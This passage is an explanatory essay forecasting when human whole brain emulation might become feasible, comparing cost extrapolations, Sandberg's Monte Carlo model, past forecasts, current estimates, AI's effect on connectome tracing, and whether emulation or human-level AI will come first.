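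The formula can give that forecast a rough error range. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, and their fitted line gives a K of about 0.12 for a cost that halves every 5.3 years. With their correction for related shocks, the 95% range is a factor of about 14 in either direction. The forecast of $1 per neuron in 2060 then becomes a range from 7 cents to $14, and mapping a human brain would cost between $6 billion and $1.2 trillion.

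Even this range is probably too narrow. Its scatter comes from products with regular price records, whereas connectome costs come from a handful of very different projects. Farmer and Lafond also left out the 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear power, and a forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will stall. When they tested forecasts further ahead, real progress was slightly slower than predicted, and every date in the table lies further ahead than their longest test.

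### The slowest step sets the date

Brain emulation requires all of its parts to be ready, so a forecast for the whole project should be later than a forecast for a typical part. If scanning, neuroscience and computing each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, and their chances are independent, the probability that all three are ready by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%. For the whole project to have a 50% chance, each part would need a chance of about 79%.

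Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this reasoning into a forecast. A Monte Carlo model runs a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts the results. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg drew the following:

1. The level of detail an emulation needs, centred near level 5 of the 2008 roadmap (the currents and voltages along each neuron). This determined how much computing power it would take.
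2. A computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. A future for computing power per dollar, from curves that fit past data and eventually flatten out.
4. A starting date for serious work on scanning, some time in the next 30 years.
5. The time needed to make scanning work, around ten years with a spread of ten.
6. The time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a model, counted from the same start but with a spread of 30 years.

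The date of emulation in each run was the latest of the dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg based the main results on a record of computing power compiled by Koh and Magee, and repeated the calculation in an appendix using an older record by the economist William Nordhaus.

| | Koh and Magee's record | Nordhaus's record |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
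| Emulation before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Computers never become good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |

The medians cover only the runs in which emulation eventually happened. If one run in five never succeeds, the chance of having an emulation by 2064 is 40%, not 50%.

Changing one input moved the median by only five years, but it more than doubled the share of failures and made neuroscience, rather than hardware, the most likely obstacle. This happened because the computing curves flatten out at a point that past data barely constrain. With Koh and Magee's record, the 90% range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spanned 37 orders of magnitude.

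The other inputs are guesses, as Sandberg acknowledges, and he advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt". The ten-year figure for scanning came from a comparison with the Human Genome Project, and the model set no limit on the cost of scanning. But at the speed of the best electron microscopes of 2024, 200 machines would need about 2,400 years to image a human brain. The low figure for scanning therefore reflects an optimistic assumption and doesn't show that scanning is the easy part.

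The model may be most useful for what it implies about warning signs. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will emulate small animals well before anyone can afford to emulate a human brain, and the world will have years of notice. If neuroscience is last, the field could seem stuck for a long time and then advance suddenly, because powerful enough computers would already exist. The situation in 2026 looks closer to the second pattern. Existing supercomputers can run simple networks the size of a human brain, but nobody has a validated emulation of a worm.

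### How earlier forecasts have fared

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in their 2008 roadmap that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, if models at level 5 were detailed enough. Emulations of simple mammals would come one or two decades earlier. They based these dates on trends in computing and assumed that scanning and neuroscience would keep up.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Date from supercomputer trend | Date from ordinary computers |
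|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

The roadmap describes both sets of dates as the earliest at which $1 million would buy enough computing power, but the supercomputer dates appear to contain a mistake. They match a calculation that starts with Roadrunner, which reached 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008 but cost about $100 million, and adds 3.7 years for every further factor of ten. By the roadmap's price formula, $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second in about 2026, not 2019.

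2019 was quite a good forecast of when the world's fastest machine would reach that speed, which supercomputers first passed in 2022. The memory forecast was much worse. The roadmap projected that $1 million would buy 8 petabytes by 2019, enough for a spiking model of a human brain, but El Capitan, which cost hundreds of times as much, has 5.4 petabytes.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and funding for large automated scanning facilities to hold the field back. They were half right, since *State of Brain Emulation 2025* names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It is too early to judge their prediction that simple mammals would be emulated in roughly the 2030s.

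In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that if his Blue Brain Project succeeded, he would send a hologram of a whole-brain emulation to speak to them in ten years, which did not happen. The project grew into the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort with a budget of about a billion euros. According to *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026), neuroscientists protested in open letters, Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project turned partly to building software and databases for other researchers.

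Mineault blames the failure on poor management and on an attempt to simulate details that nobody had measured or yet had the tools to measure. Over the same years, the Allen Institute set out to catalogue the brain's cell types and connections, and delivered the datasets it had promised. Mineault concludes that a detailed plan with a budget and an organisation behind it usually reaches its goals, even over decades.

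Short extrapolations have a good record. Stevenson and Kording's forecast for electrodes and Van Horn and Toga's for fMRI data were both accurate, but they covered only one or two doublings, and a human connectome is 19 doublings away.

### Current estimates

Schons bases one of the most detailed recent forecasts on more than 3,500 hours of research with colleagues and discussions with over 50 researchers. He expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would be almost 2100 at the latest. Either project could also cost ten times as much.

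His central date requires faster progress than in the past. With a mapping budget of $30 billion, each human neuron could cost at most 35 cents to map. To fall from $100 to that level by 2048, the cost would have to halve every 2.8 years, about twice as fast as it has since 1986. The $30 billion budget is also less than the $100 billion he estimates for a first human map, based on current prices for microscopes and storage. The first human emulation he has in mind would be generic, combining data from many people, and wouldn't preserve anyone's memories or personality.

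Some specialists are far more optimistic. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years. McIntyre thought researchers could scan every synapse in a year for less than $100 million, a thousandth of Schons's estimate. At the same meeting, Logan Collins suggested that a single purpose-built X-ray beamline could image an expanded human brain in about a year, though imaging with voxels fine enough for tracing might take longer.

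| Forecast | Made in | Animal | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, at the Foresight Institute workshop | 2023 | Human | 2028 |
| Schons | 2026 | Fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 |
| Schons | 2026 | Mouse | 2030s, or ten years later |
| Schons | 2026 | Human | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Sandberg, median of successful runs | 2014 | Human | 2064 |

McIntyre's date now looks out of reach, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Even short-term forecasts for small animals can slip. Schons wrote in early 2026 that the team mapping a zebrafish larva whose brain activity had been recorded expected to finish the connectome that year. In September, Januszewski and Jain announced only a preliminary version of a dataset combining activity and wiring in one larva.

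Schons's date of the late 2040s seems the earliest reasonable one for a human emulation, and meeting it would require both large budgets and a sharp fall in costs. Sandberg's date of 2064 is no better founded, but it allows more time for progress in neuroscience, which has no trend to extrapolate.

### What AI can speed up

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the work. AI has already changed that for tracing neurons, though the size of the change depends on whether it is measured in money or time.

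Proofreading makes up nearly all of the Wellcome Trust's cost estimate for mapping a mouse brain. If AI did it for free, the total cost would fall by a factor of 35 to 70. The project is estimated to take up to 17 years, including about five for imaging. Even if every other step were instant, the project would be only 3.4 times as fast unless it had funding for more microscopes.

AI could therefore cause a large but one-off drop in the cost per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that the cost will fall 100-fold in five years, to about $1 by 2030, halving every nine months. Even the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology that Farmer and Lafond studied, took about ten months to halve. The projection is more plausible as the effect of automating one expensive step, proofreading, than as a continuation of the old trend. Google's PATHFINDER has already cut proofreading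 time greatly on one set of images, and Januszewski and Jain report that training on artificial neurons has since made the system faster and more accurate.

A cost of $1 per neuron by 2030 is likely only for small animals. Proofreading becomes a smaller share of the cost once software does most of it. The remaining expense is imaging, which grows with the volume of tissue, and a human neuron takes up far more volume than a fly neuron.

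After that drop, progress would depend on microscopes. At 2024 prices, enough electron microscopes to image a human brain in one year would cost about $240 billion. The amount of tissue such a microscope can image per dollar seems to have doubled every two years between 2020 and 2024. If that continued, the microscopes would cost $10 billion in the early 2030s and $1 billion in about 2040. This is the most encouraging extrapolation, but it is based on only two microscope designs and covers only imaging.

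Schons doubts that AI will speed up everything else to the same degree. Emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical. Gels take time to set and stains take time to soak in, however good the software is. Much of the skill comes from years of practice in the lab. New discoveries could also add work, for example if an accurate model turned out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

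AI might get around some of these limits. It could design better stains and microscopes, control robots that process many samples at once, or learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, without recordings of that neuron. At the 2023 workshop, David Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading people within ten years. He wanted AI to fill in missing values from images of dead tissue and researchers to check the results on slices of living human brain. Each check still takes laboratory time, and a failed scan destroys the brain. The rules by which synapses change during learning may take the longest to work out, since testing them means waiting for living synapses to change.

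Farmer and Lafond's forecasts held up reasonably well even though their records include several sudden changes of trend. On balance, AI is a good reason to discard the slow historical rate at which the cost of tracing has fallen. It is a weaker reason to forecast an earlier date for the whole project, because that date depends on whichever step AI helps least.

### Which comes first, emulation or human-level AI?

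The 2023 workshop was held partly because its organisers hoped emulation might make advanced AI safer. Software copied from human brains might share human values, so having some before AI systems became too powerful could be useful. The organisers accepted that this would work only if human-level AI was not very close and a concerted effort could speed up emulation considerably.

Both conditions now look doubtful. Schons originally took up the subject for similar reasons, but says the speed of AI development has made him less certain of them. For emulation to arrive first, human-level AI would have to take another twenty years by his central estimate, and almost forty by Sandberg's median. Kurzweil, whose forecast made brain scanning a route to human-level AI, expects such AI in 2029, when researchers will probably still be working on the first map of a mouse brain.

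Companies also have less commercial reason to hurry. Jacob Cannell argued at the workshop that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more than equally capable AI. A company that wants intelligent software has little reason to spend tens of billions of dollars scanning a brain if it can train a model for less. That leaves medicine, basic science and the wish to preserve particular people as the main reasons to pay for emulation.

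Advanced AI is much more likely to come first and help build the first human emulation. The doubling times in the table would then be unreliable, because they describe how fast human researchers improved their tools. The work would still need microscopes, tissue and experiments on living neurons, so emulation would probably come years after human-level AI, even with unlimited expert labour.
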